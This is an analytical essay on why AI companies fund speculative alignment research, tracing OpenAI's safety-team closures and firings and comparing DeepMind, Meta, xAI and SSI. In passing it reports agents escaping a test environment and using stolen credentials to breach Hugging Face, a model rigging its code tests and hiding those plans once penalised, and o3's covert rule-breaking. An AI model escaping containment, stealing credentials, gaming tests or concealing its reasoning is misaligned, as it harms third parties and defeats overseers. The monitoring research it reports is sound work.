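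This is the closest thing to a stated reason for the change, and it fits the payoff explanation well, because testing protects a product that is about to go on sale. But a leader who still thought superintelligence was dangerous, and had come to believe that nobody could learn much about controlling it before it existed, would also have moved the money to testing.

### The teams that OpenAI closed later

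Most of the teams involved in OpenAI's reorganisations after Superalignment did other kinds of work, although press reports often list these reorganisations as further steps in the same retreat.

| Team | What happened | Main work | Speculative alignment research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Closed, May 2024 | Supervising systems more capable than people | Yes |
| AGI Readiness | Closed, October 2024 | Advice on preparing OpenAI and the world for AGI | No |
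| Mission Alignment | Closed, February 2026 | Keeping the company to its stated purpose | Mostly not |
| Safety Systems | Moved under a research executive, July 2026 | Safety of current and upcoming models | In small part |
| Preparedness | Split up in July 2026, or still in existence, depending on the account | Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Mostly not |

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced his resignation and the end of his team at the same time in October 2024, so outsiders can't tell which decision led to the other. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members joined other teams. Brundage thought no frontier company was ready for AGI, and he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. He said he was leaving mainly for independence, since he had found the limits on what he could publish too tight. He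 also said OpenAI had offered to support his work elsewhere.

His colleague Rosie Campbell was less content. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, she testified in *Musk v. Altman* that OpenAI let team members look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none where she could do the work she wanted. She also worried that the directors who joined after the November crisis had less experience with safety than their predecessors. The site dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024 as well, about six months after it closed, so its dates are not reliable.

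Altman set up the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, on the day Murati announced that she was leaving, and put Joshua Achiam in charge. Despite its name, it was not mainly an alignment research team. Achiam had done research on safe reinforcement learning and had a reputation for bluntness. *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026), a Chinese technology article, retells a story from his testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. In 2018 Achiam asked Elon Musk whether developing AGI at Tesla would sacrifice safety, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues, including some who later founded Anthropic, gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy with an inscription urging him never to stop being a jackass for safety.

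OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and made the team's leader, Achiam, its chief futurist. The company said that the team's staff were still doing similar work. A Chinese business report, *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), describes the new post as largely honorary and says that Achiam lost the power to review products before launch. He left OpenAI in July 2026, citing only long reflection and a belief that he could now pursue the mission from outside. The team had already closed by then, so his departure can't have caused the closure.

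Some thinking about the distant future continued in another part of the company. 徐 reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, joined OpenAI that July to run a strategic futures team under the chief strategy officer. His subjects include regulation, the labour market and possible government limits on AI systems improving themselves. This work is about which rules future AI should follow, which is a separate problem from getting AI systems to follow them.

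Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the same month. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes his responsibilities as model alignment, rule-based rewards (in which written rules help score a model's answers during training) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan's article is inconsistent about whether Heidecke left before or after the reorganisation, so this case can't show whether the old structure depended on him.

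The dispute over Preparedness is partly about what "disbanded" means. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shut down the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the story, then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

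The disagreement is about whether one team still has an overview of every catastrophic risk. That could matter a great deal for safety, but it has little bearing on speculative alignment research. The Preparedness team studied whether a model could help someone build a weapon and, if so, how to contain it. It also studied AI self-improvement, a longer-term concern. A company that intends to sell a model needs answers to most of these questions soon, whatever its leaders believe about superintelligence.

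### The firings of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The firings followed a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

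ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what they are doing and why. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

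*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the letter with both an internal memo and a public statement. Outsiders can't settle the argument without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policy said. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone might break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety.

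What happens to their work will be better evidence about funding than the reason for the firings. If OpenAI hires replacements and continues the monitoring research, it has punished three people but kept the programme, whereas eliminating their posts would be a cut. The researchers' fear of a chilling effect also bears on funding, because outsiders learned about Superalignment's shortage only from people inside the company. The next shortage would be much harder to discover if employees were afraid to speak.

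### What continued after Superalignment closed

John Schulman, another of OpenAI's co-founders, took over the alignment work when Leike left. He moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, but said he wasn't leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in the field. Either this contradicts Leike's account or conditions improved after Leike left. Schulman may also have wanted to part on good terms.

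Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned because he lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, estimated that August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. His count included people who did no alignment research and left out anyone who did it on a team with another name.

OpenAI still published research on supervising strong models with weaker ones, which was Superalignment's subject, after it closed that team. In March 2025, ten months after the closure, its researchers published a paper in which they used GPT-4o to read the written reasoning of a more capable model working on programming tasks. GPT-4o often caught the stronger model planning to cheat, for example by rigging the tests that checked its code. When the researchers penalised such thoughts in training, the stronger model sometimes kept cheating but stopped writing down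 its plans.

In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research reported on an attempt to train models not to break rules secretly. In their tests, the rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model also became more likely to recognise when it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Together with Balesni's work on monitoring and the $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, this research is strong evidence that OpenAI kept paying for alignment research after the people who had sponsored it left.

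They also suggest which kind of research survives most easily. These experiments used existing models, and the misbehaviour was already a problem for a company selling agents that write code unsupervised. The Hugging Face incident made monitoring more urgent. A profit-seeking company would have kept this research and dropped projects with more distant uses. Publications don't reveal how many such projects OpenAI dropped, because a project that never gets computing power seldom leads to a paper.

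Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after resigning. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which was close to Superalignment's original programme. The closure therefore moved some speculative research from one company to another, so spending on it would fall by less across the industry than at OpenAI. Leike's conviction lasted longer than OpenAI's support. Anthropic's decision to hire him is harder to interpret, since a company that cared only about profit might also have wanted one of the inventors of RLHF.

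### Competing explanations for the closure

Superalignment's position got worse when it did because the team lost its sponsor. Leike's conviction was not enough to get the chips, though he was as committed as anyone and stayed for six months after Sutskever stopped working. In a company that divides its compute every quarter, a project with a distant payoff needs someone powerful to argue for it each time.

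Commercial pressure made the chips so hard to get. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, a lawyer asked Campbell whether AI development required enormous amounts of compute, and she acknowledged that commercial products needed it. Fortune (2024) also described an influx of employees from product, sales and marketing into OpenAI, whose early staff had come from AI research and safety.

Demand for products can end a programme even if nobody's beliefs or values change. In the earlier example, a $300 million programme broke even at a probability of about 24%. If the same chips could earn twice as much elsewhere, the programme effectively costs $600 million and breaks even at about 48%. A profit-seeking leader who puts the probability at 40% would fund it at the old cost but not at the new one. A leader who puts the probability at 10% would refuse at the new cost even if they gave full weight to benefits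 for strangers. But demand for ChatGPT had been growing since late 2022, so it doesn't explain why access to compute worsened just after the board crisis.

Personal conflict does explain that. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, and a chief executive who survives such a vote has reasons unrelated to alignment to weaken his opponent's team. If this was the main cause, funding should have recovered under someone Altman trusted. Schulman's praise for the company's support suggests that it did, but he stayed in the job only about three months. Kahn quotes no source calling the refusals revenge, and if the source who traced the shortage to the team's beginning is right, the crisis was not the original cause.

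The most favourable interpretation for OpenAI is that other teams absorbed the Superalignment researchers. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considers the case for placing them in the main research division rather than a separate team, but grants that critics have good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people training the next model can test their ideas on it sooner, and their methods are more likely to reach the product. On this view, closing the team could have left the amount of alignment research unchanged.

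When a safety team is absorbed into other teams, outsiders can't easily tell whether its work continues or slowly stops. OpenAI has offered some version of the claim that the work continues for Superalignment, Mission Alignment and Preparedness, and it may be true in all three cases. But a separate team has a leader who can resign in protest and a budget that people can compare with what was promised. Once its members are spread across a research division, a manager can move them to other projects one at a time without anyone outside noticing. Relabelling also distorts the leadership-change test, because Superalignment's creation exaggerated the growth of alignment research and its closure probably exaggerated the decline.

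Salib also considered a more innocent possibility, that OpenAI no longer needed the team because it had solved the problem or learned that its systems would never be dangerous. He rejected it because Sutskever and Leike could then easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable instead of resigning. Their resignations are good evidence that they still believed in the danger, but weaker evidence about Altman, who might have changed his mind. Even if he had, Salib thought that closing the team after ten months would be irresponsible, given how serious the company had said the danger was.

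He concluded that OpenAI had probably abandoned safety for profit. He was writing within a week of the closure, before the papers on monitoring came out, and he treated safety as a single thing that a company either takes seriously or doesn't. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI kept paying for alignment research on models it had or was about to have, but was unwilling to give up large amounts of compute for research on systems that didn't exist. The payoff explanation predicts roughly this, although losing Sutskever probably made the outcome worse for his team.

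Superalignment was also the only OpenAI team that did mainly speculative alignment research, so the later closures of other teams aren't comparable cases. Sutskever's fall from power, the board crisis and the growing demand for chips all came within the team's ten months. The most useful evidence would be its quarterly compute allocation, which is missing. If its share was already tiny in the autumn of 2023, Sutskever's influence had made little difference to it. If its share fell sharply that winter while other long-term research kept its chips, the loss of a sponsor or a personal quarrel would be a much better explanation than commercial pressure.

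## Companies with other mixes of belief and revenue

Several possible causes overlapped at OpenAI. Comparing companies that build similar models in the same years helps separate these causes, because the companies face much the same technology and competition for chips. Companies with similar markets should fund similar amounts of speculative alignment research if expected payoff explains the funding, whereas funding should follow leaders' beliefs if conviction explains it. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) combine belief and revenue in different ways.

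### Papers, grades and frameworks as measures

None of these four companies publishes an alignment budget. The best substitute is a count of papers in the Future of Life Institute's index, which extends a list that AI Lab Watch began. The index includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. The count is broader than speculative alignment research because it includes tests for dangerous capabilities as well as scalable oversight and interpretability. The last column gives the institute's grade for "existential safety", meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

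| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total | Existential safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | F |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |

A panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades and decided how to weigh the evidence. They judged whether a company's preparations were adequate, not how much it spent. Meta, with nine papers, and xAI, with none, both got an F. The institute's overall scores are even less useful for gauging spending. They also cover watermarks, user privacy, whistleblowing and military contracts, so a company could raise its score a good deal without hiring any alignment researchers.

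Safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, have a similar limitation, because writing down a commitment is easy until the company has to keep it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Even though commitments are easy to write, the median score was only 18%, a third of the 54% that a company would have scored by copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

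Stelling and colleagues also found that measures against loss of control were especially underdeveloped, with companies usually describing open research directions instead of safeguards. These measures are the part of a framework closest to speculative alignment research, but a list of research directions doesn't show whether anyone has the staff or compute to pursue them. The researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not match what companies do.

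### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders expected artificial general intelligence when few other researchers did, and they worried about it. They sold the company to Google in 2014 under terms that ruled out military use of its technology. They later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

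The merger was a response to ChatGPT. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), a Chinese profile of a DeepMind philosopher, describes how the freedom to do pure research shrank as Google's future came to depend on DeepMind's models. Hassabis compared the competition with OpenAI and Microsoft to wartime and has acknowledged that it has taken AI development off the careful path he once planned. Google has also agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, despite the 2014 condition. Anthropic refused much the same terms and lost the federal government as a customer.

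The founders therefore lost on independence and military work, but DeepMind kept publishing safety research. It published 13 papers in 2023, 9 in 2025, and 7 in the first five months of 2026, a pace of about 17 a year. These figures can't show the merger's effect because they begin in the year it happened. DeepMind also lost its lead, falling from 59% of the three leading companies' papers in 2023 to 24% in 2025, mostly because Anthropic's output nearly tripled.

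Some of this work is clearly speculative. In April 2025 DeepMind's safety team published a long plan for preventing severe harm from AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults. Under the plan, developers would address misalignment by trying to train the model to have the right goals and by building security measures around it to limit the damage if that fails. Before using the model, they would have to argue from evidence either that it lacks a dangerous ability or that the security measures would catch it misbehaving.

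In December 2025 the company's interpretability researchers gave up the ambition of reverse-engineering whole neural networks and turned to more practical methods that they could test on measurable tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden goal. The change is weak evidence of commercial pressure, even though a manager who wanted quicker returns would have approved of it. The researchers explained it by the field's successes and failures, and their stated aim was still to make AGI go well.

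DeepMind's promises changed more than its research did. In the first version of its safety framework, DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment if its safeguards fell behind. In the next version, it said only that its response might involve a pause, and later versions contain no such commitment. Google could lose a large part of its AI business in a pause, while a research team costs very little by Google's standards. The institute estimates that DeepMind's fund for outside safety researchers is $5 million to $15 million a year, which is less than Google's revenue in half an hour.

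DeepMind's history is consistent with Google making the expensive decisions while the founders decide how to spend a research budget small enough that Google barely notices it. If so, the founders' conviction would explain why the money goes to alignment, and Google's wealth would explain why nobody objects. But Google also sells its models to businesses and to over a billion consumers, so a profit-seeking manager might have funded much of the same research.

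The founders still say they are worried. Shane Legg, another founder and now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, warned in September 2026 that capabilities must not get ahead of safety, according to 凤凰网's Chinese account of a *Financial Times* interview, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He also kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. That stability is useful evidence of conviction as belief, because Legg first made the forecast publicly before the recent commercial race.

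That same month he, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute to study the effects of AGI. In one of its opening essays, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for deception. In making this safety argument, they also criticise a rival's product, describing a worrying decline in the readability of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They warn that competition weakens companies' incentive to do better.

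Google DeepMind may soon offer a better test of how a leadership change affects alignment research. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced changes there in August, and 凤凰网 referred to Hassabis in September as DeepMind's chairman. If he has handed daily control to someone else, the number of alignment papers over the next two years will help show how much that research depended on him. Google is also moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear that the team will lose access and independence. But responsibility work mostly concerns how people use current products, so the move is weak evidence about alignment research.

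### Meta

Meta, like Google, earns most of its money from advertising and can afford almost any research programme it wants. Meta's long-time chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, thought fears of human extinction from AI were absurd. Google DeepMind has published more than four times as many safety papers as Meta since 2023, a difference the conviction explanation predicts.

Expected payoff can explain some of the gap. For years Meta gave away the weights of its main language models, which anyone could retrain to remove the safeguards. It had no paying customers for those models and little control over how safe they stayed, so it received a smaller share of the benefit from alignment than a company that sells access. LeCun's influence is also easy to overstate. He stopped managing Meta's research laboratory in 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company and its budget throughout.

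In June 2025 Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang, the head of a data-labelling company, to lead it. LeCun announced his departure that November. Wang talks about AI risk very differently from LeCun. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint. He also criticised people in the industry who portray superintelligence as inevitable, and said nobody should accept a handover of society to AI.

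Some of Meta's practices changed after he arrived. Meta published three relevant papers in the first five months of 2026, up from one in all of 2025. In April 2026 it added loss of control to its safety framework as a risk category. It now has a team with "alignment" in its name and a director of alignment and risk. The institute raised Meta's overall score from 1.10 in the December 2025 edition to 1.32.

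Three papers are too few to establish a trend or to credit Wang's beliefs for all this, and Meta had published five in 2024 while LeCun was still there. A California law requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks also took effect in January 2026, and Meta moved from open models towards a mixture of open and closed ones, which lets it keep more of the benefit from making them safe. Meta also weakened its framework in the same revision, replacing the instruction to stop developing a model that reached the most dangerous level with an instruction to continue with safeguards.

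Meta's other appointments don't clearly support either explanation. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reports that Dawn Song, who became vice president of AI research in June 2026, wants economically valuable agents that add to what people can do instead of replacing them. The institute found no Meta programme that funds or mentors outside safety researchers. Such a programme would be better evidence of concern for others than a new team, since the company would capture little of the benefit.

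### xAI

Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and has paid for safety research himself. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which distributed it to outside researchers. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI and signed the institute's open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

xAI has a founder with strong conviction but little apparent alignment research, so conviction alone does not seem to be enough. The institute found no relevant papers from the company, no grants or mentoring for outsiders, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024, but it still described itself as one in court for about another year. Its August 2025 framework contains numerical risk thresholds, but the panel found no procedure connecting them to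 decisions about releasing a model.

Musk may believe in the danger and still see little use for speculative alignment research. When he introduced xAI, he argued that an AI that tried above all to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because people make the universe more interesting. Someone who believes this can see building the product as the safety plan. Even a leader who is nearly certain the danger is real will not fund alignment research if he thinks it has almost no chance of working. xAI also started years after its main rivals, so it had a strong reason to use every chip to catch up.

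xAI's record is awkward for the payoff explanation too. The company sells a chatbot, Grok, in competition with ChatGPT and Claude, so a similar market should have produced at least some similar research. Perhaps xAI's customers care less about safety, or perhaps a company that is behind can rely on methods that its rivals have already published. Rosenberg's argument that companies need researchers to use other people's research would still justify a small team.

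At least one former xAI engineer says he pushed the company to do more on safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he has sued and now runs an AI safety think tank. 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) identifies him as Devin Kim, who left in September 2025, and says he repeatedly criticised xAI for neglecting safety while it developed Grok. These are allegations, and neither xAI nor its owner had commented when the report appeared. Kim's main worries were that Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Both concern a current product, so the case will reveal little about research on future systems, even if he wins.

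SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion, and the business was renamed SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Its overall score in the institute's index fell from 1.17 before the sale to 0.65 after it. xAI had no alignment research before the sale, so the change of owner can't have caused a cut. Likely causes of the fall include reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, and xAI's first failure to return the institute's survey. In September the company advertised safety upgrades in a new model (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The index had stopped collecting evidence in June, but improvements to a product on sale would not have counted as speculative research anyway.

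### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. Safe superintelligence is the company's only stated goal and its only planned product. The Chinese technology article *Ilya新模型要来了？* (机器之心, 2026) describes a plan to develop capability and safety together while avoiding the pressure of frequent product releases. Judged by its stated aims, SSI is the strongest case of conviction in the industry, since it had no revenue for alignment research to protect.

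SSI's investors can have completely different reasons for funding its research than Sutskever has for doing it. SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) puts the total it has raised at $7 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia took a large stake in July 2026 and that SSI expected to have ten times as much compute within a year. Venture capitalists seldom pay this much for a public good. They probably expect Sutskever, who helped start the modern era of AI, to build something extremely valuable, and Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI needs.

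Gross, an investor and entrepreneur, was SSI's chief executive until the end of June 2025, when he left and later joined Meta. Sutskever took over. If the conviction explanation is right, SSI should do at least as much alignment research under Sutskever as it did under Gross. But SSI had published no research by August 2026, so outsiders can't tell what it worked on before or after the change.

Sutskever co-led Superalignment, so he probably wants to do this work, and at SSI no sales department competes with him for compute. That may not last. 机器之心 and Globes both reported in late August that the company seemed close to presenting its first model. If SSI sells that model, customers will want more of its compute, and how SSI divides it would then be evidence of what its leaders will give up for this work.

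### Comparing the companies

| Company | Leaders' declared concern | Money | Published safety research | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | High | Google's revenue | Large | Either |
| Meta until mid-2025 | Low from its chief scientist | Advertising revenue | Little | Conviction, though open models also reduced the payoff |
| Meta since mid-2025 | High from its new AI chief | Advertising revenue | Little, possibly growing | Either |
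| xAI | High | Investors, then SpaceX | None found | Neither in its simple form |
| SSI | High, and its stated purpose | Investors, no known revenue | None | Unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud | Little sign of any | Large revenue | Little | Conviction |
| Mistral | Leaders play down the danger | Smaller revenue | None found | Either |

The companies that publish the most alignment research have leaders who worry about AI risk, and they employed alignment researchers before the commercial race began. Money alone doesn't explain how much a company publishes. Alibaba and Meta are rich and publish little, while Anthropic published seven relevant papers in 2023, when it had just begun to sell Claude. Declared concern alone doesn't explain it either, since xAI has declared concern and publishes little.

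Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Their leaders made the same choice despite having held very different views about the danger. A company that stops alone may lose its customers to rivals, so its leaders may abandon a promise to pause even if they believe the danger is serious. Alignment research costs far less than pausing, so leaders' beliefs can affect it more.

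The sample is too small to support much more than that. Five of the companies in the paper count now have large revenues: Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three whose leaders have warned about AI for longest take the top three places, which would happen one time in ten if papers had nothing to do with leaders' views. Adding xAI weakens the result. Of the 15 ways to choose which four of the six companies have worried leaders, four would favour the conviction explanation at least as much as the real ranking does, so such a pattern would appear by chance 27% of the time. The companies also aren't independent cases, because they hire one another's staff and copy one another's methods.

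Researchers also choose where to work. Suppose two companies each employ 20 alignment researchers, and 10 of them move to the one whose chief executive shares their fears. One company now has 30 and the other 10. Comparing the two would seem to show that leaders' beliefs strongly affect funding, even though neither leader has decided to spend more and the industry does no more research than before. Researchers can also influence leaders' beliefs, since a chief executive who spends years among worried researchers may come to share their worries.

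Differences in disclosure distort the comparison further. Leaders who value other people's safety have more reason to publish, so counting papers exaggerates the gap in spending between them and leaders who care only about profit. A laboratory that publishes nothing has the same paper count whether it gives half its compute to alignment or none. The institute's survey does little to correct this. DeepMind returned it without describing its safety teams, Alibaba and Mistral did not return it, and SSI isn't in the index.

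## Staff who care about the mission

Researchers choose where to work, and a company that needs them may have to fund what they care about. In this way, staff can sustain speculative alignment research that customers won't pay for and the chief executive wouldn't choose. Researchers who are unhappy with a company's priorities can leave or start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did. Those who like the work may accept less pay to do it.

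### How staff conviction becomes a business reason

In the earlier example of a $300 million programme, a leader who cared only about profit and put the chance of success at 10% expected to lose about $176 million. If losing a top researcher costs the company $10 million in recruitment and delayed work, the programme would cover that loss by keeping 18 researchers who would otherwise leave. Lower pay could also cover it, since the company would save about $176 million in today's money if 105 researchers each accepted $500,000 a year less for five years.

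With H as the total value of these benefits, a profit-seeking company funds the research when

p × s × B + H > C.

H depends on what the researchers believe about AI, whereas p is the leader's own estimate. A programme can therefore survive under a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary. But H doesn't depend on whether the research works, so such a leader would look for the cheapest programme that keeps the staff happy.

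Researchers can tell more easily than outsiders when a company isn't properly supporting their programme, because they know whether they got the chips they asked for, but their colleagues may not know this. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that information about safety procedures stayed within separate groups, so it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

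The main alternative to funding a programme is paying researchers more to stay. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for elite researchers pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. One such researcher can cost as much as the whole programme in the example, so research that persuaded even two or three of them to stay would be a bargain. But xAI and Meta have both recruited well-known researchers while publishing little or no alignment research, so many good researchers must be willing to work without it.

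A departing employee hurts the old employer most by founding a rival. The rival may also become a new funder of alignment research, but its funding would depend on its founder. Gioino (2026) notes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies a mission guardian.

### What scientists give up for work they value

The best-known evidence that scientists accept lower pay for work they like comes from biology. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied PhD biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs and were open to working outside universities. Stern compared the offers each person received during the same job search. Comparing salaries between people would have been misleading, because the most able scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom.

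Stern collected data on 107 biologists between June 1998 and June 1999. After he removed jobs outside research and people with only one offer, 66 biologists with 166 offers remained. The average salary offered was a little over $60,000. Employers that let their scientists publish offered the same person about 25% less, on average, than employers that didn't. The discount disappeared when Stern didn't account for differences between people.

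A company might also have a reason to pay publishing scientists more, because they hear about new discoveries sooner and so do more productive research. The company could share that gain with them. Stern concluded that the scientists' preference for open research outweighed this effect. By his estimate, a company that paid 20% less could employ nearly 15% more scientists of the same ability.

The 25% figure is uncertain because it probably rests on about a dozen jobs that banned publication. The salary analysis used only 123 offers, and more than nine in ten jobs allowed publication. The pay discount was also smaller and less certain when Stern left out academic jobs. The 2004 version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* again found lower pay at employers that encouraged open science only when it compared offers made to the same person.

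A later and much larger study, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), found that scientists differ a great deal in how much they value publishing. It used data on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who wanted to contribute to society or win recognition from their peers put a higher price on publishing, while those who cared more about money put a lower one.

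Candidates from top universities who rated their own ability highly valued publishing more, but they cost more to hire even for jobs that let them publish. A frontier company competing for such people should therefore expect an alignment programme to reduce the very high salaries it has to offer them only somewhat.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

These studies measured the value of being allowed to publish, which also helps a scientist's career. An AI researcher might want to join an alignment team because its papers will be widely read, without worrying much about the danger. Either motive would benefit a company in the same way, but only the worried researcher would object if the company replaced the speculative work with something easier to publish.

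The difference in pay is harder to allow for. A quarter of the average salary in Stern's data was about $15,000. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that Anthropic was offering base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. If scientists give up a fixed sum for work they value, $15,000 is only about 4% of those salaries. If they give up a fixed proportion, a quarter is $80,000 to $101,000, and much more counting company stock. We can't tell from Stern's data which is closer to the truth for people this well paid.

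Stock also makes it hard to tell whether someone has made a sacrifice. In 2025, Amodei was unwilling to match the huge sums Meta was offering researchers, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Staff who stayed at Anthropic appeared to be giving up money for the mission. But the company's value rose from about $170 billion then to roughly $1.4 trillion at the price of its public offering in November 2026. Some who turned Meta down probably ended up richer for it, and anyone who expected this had a financial reason to stay.

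Anthropic's managers seem to see the problem. Fore relays reports that Amodei worries about keeping employees who are committed to the mission, and that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had honestly said he wouldn't be happy. Others may be less frank. Some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, where they can easily learn what the interviewer wants to hear.

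Wealth could also make staff more independent. A researcher who has already sold several million dollars' worth of stock can afford to resign on principle, while one whose shares vest over the next three years has a strong reason to keep quiet until they do.

### Retention and moves between companies

Most of the figures on who stays and who leaves come from one venture capital firm, SignalFire. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) compared how well AI companies kept their staff. According to TechRepublic, the retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, gives SignalFire's figures for how quickly companies were adding engineers.

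| Company | Staff still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in retention fits the idea that a safety mission keeps people, but its lead over DeepMind is only two points. DeepMind also has a serious alignment programme, so a safety mission could explain retention at both. But SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) lists Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in keeping top engineers, and Netflix has no comparable mission, so good pay and a stable employer may be enough to keep people.

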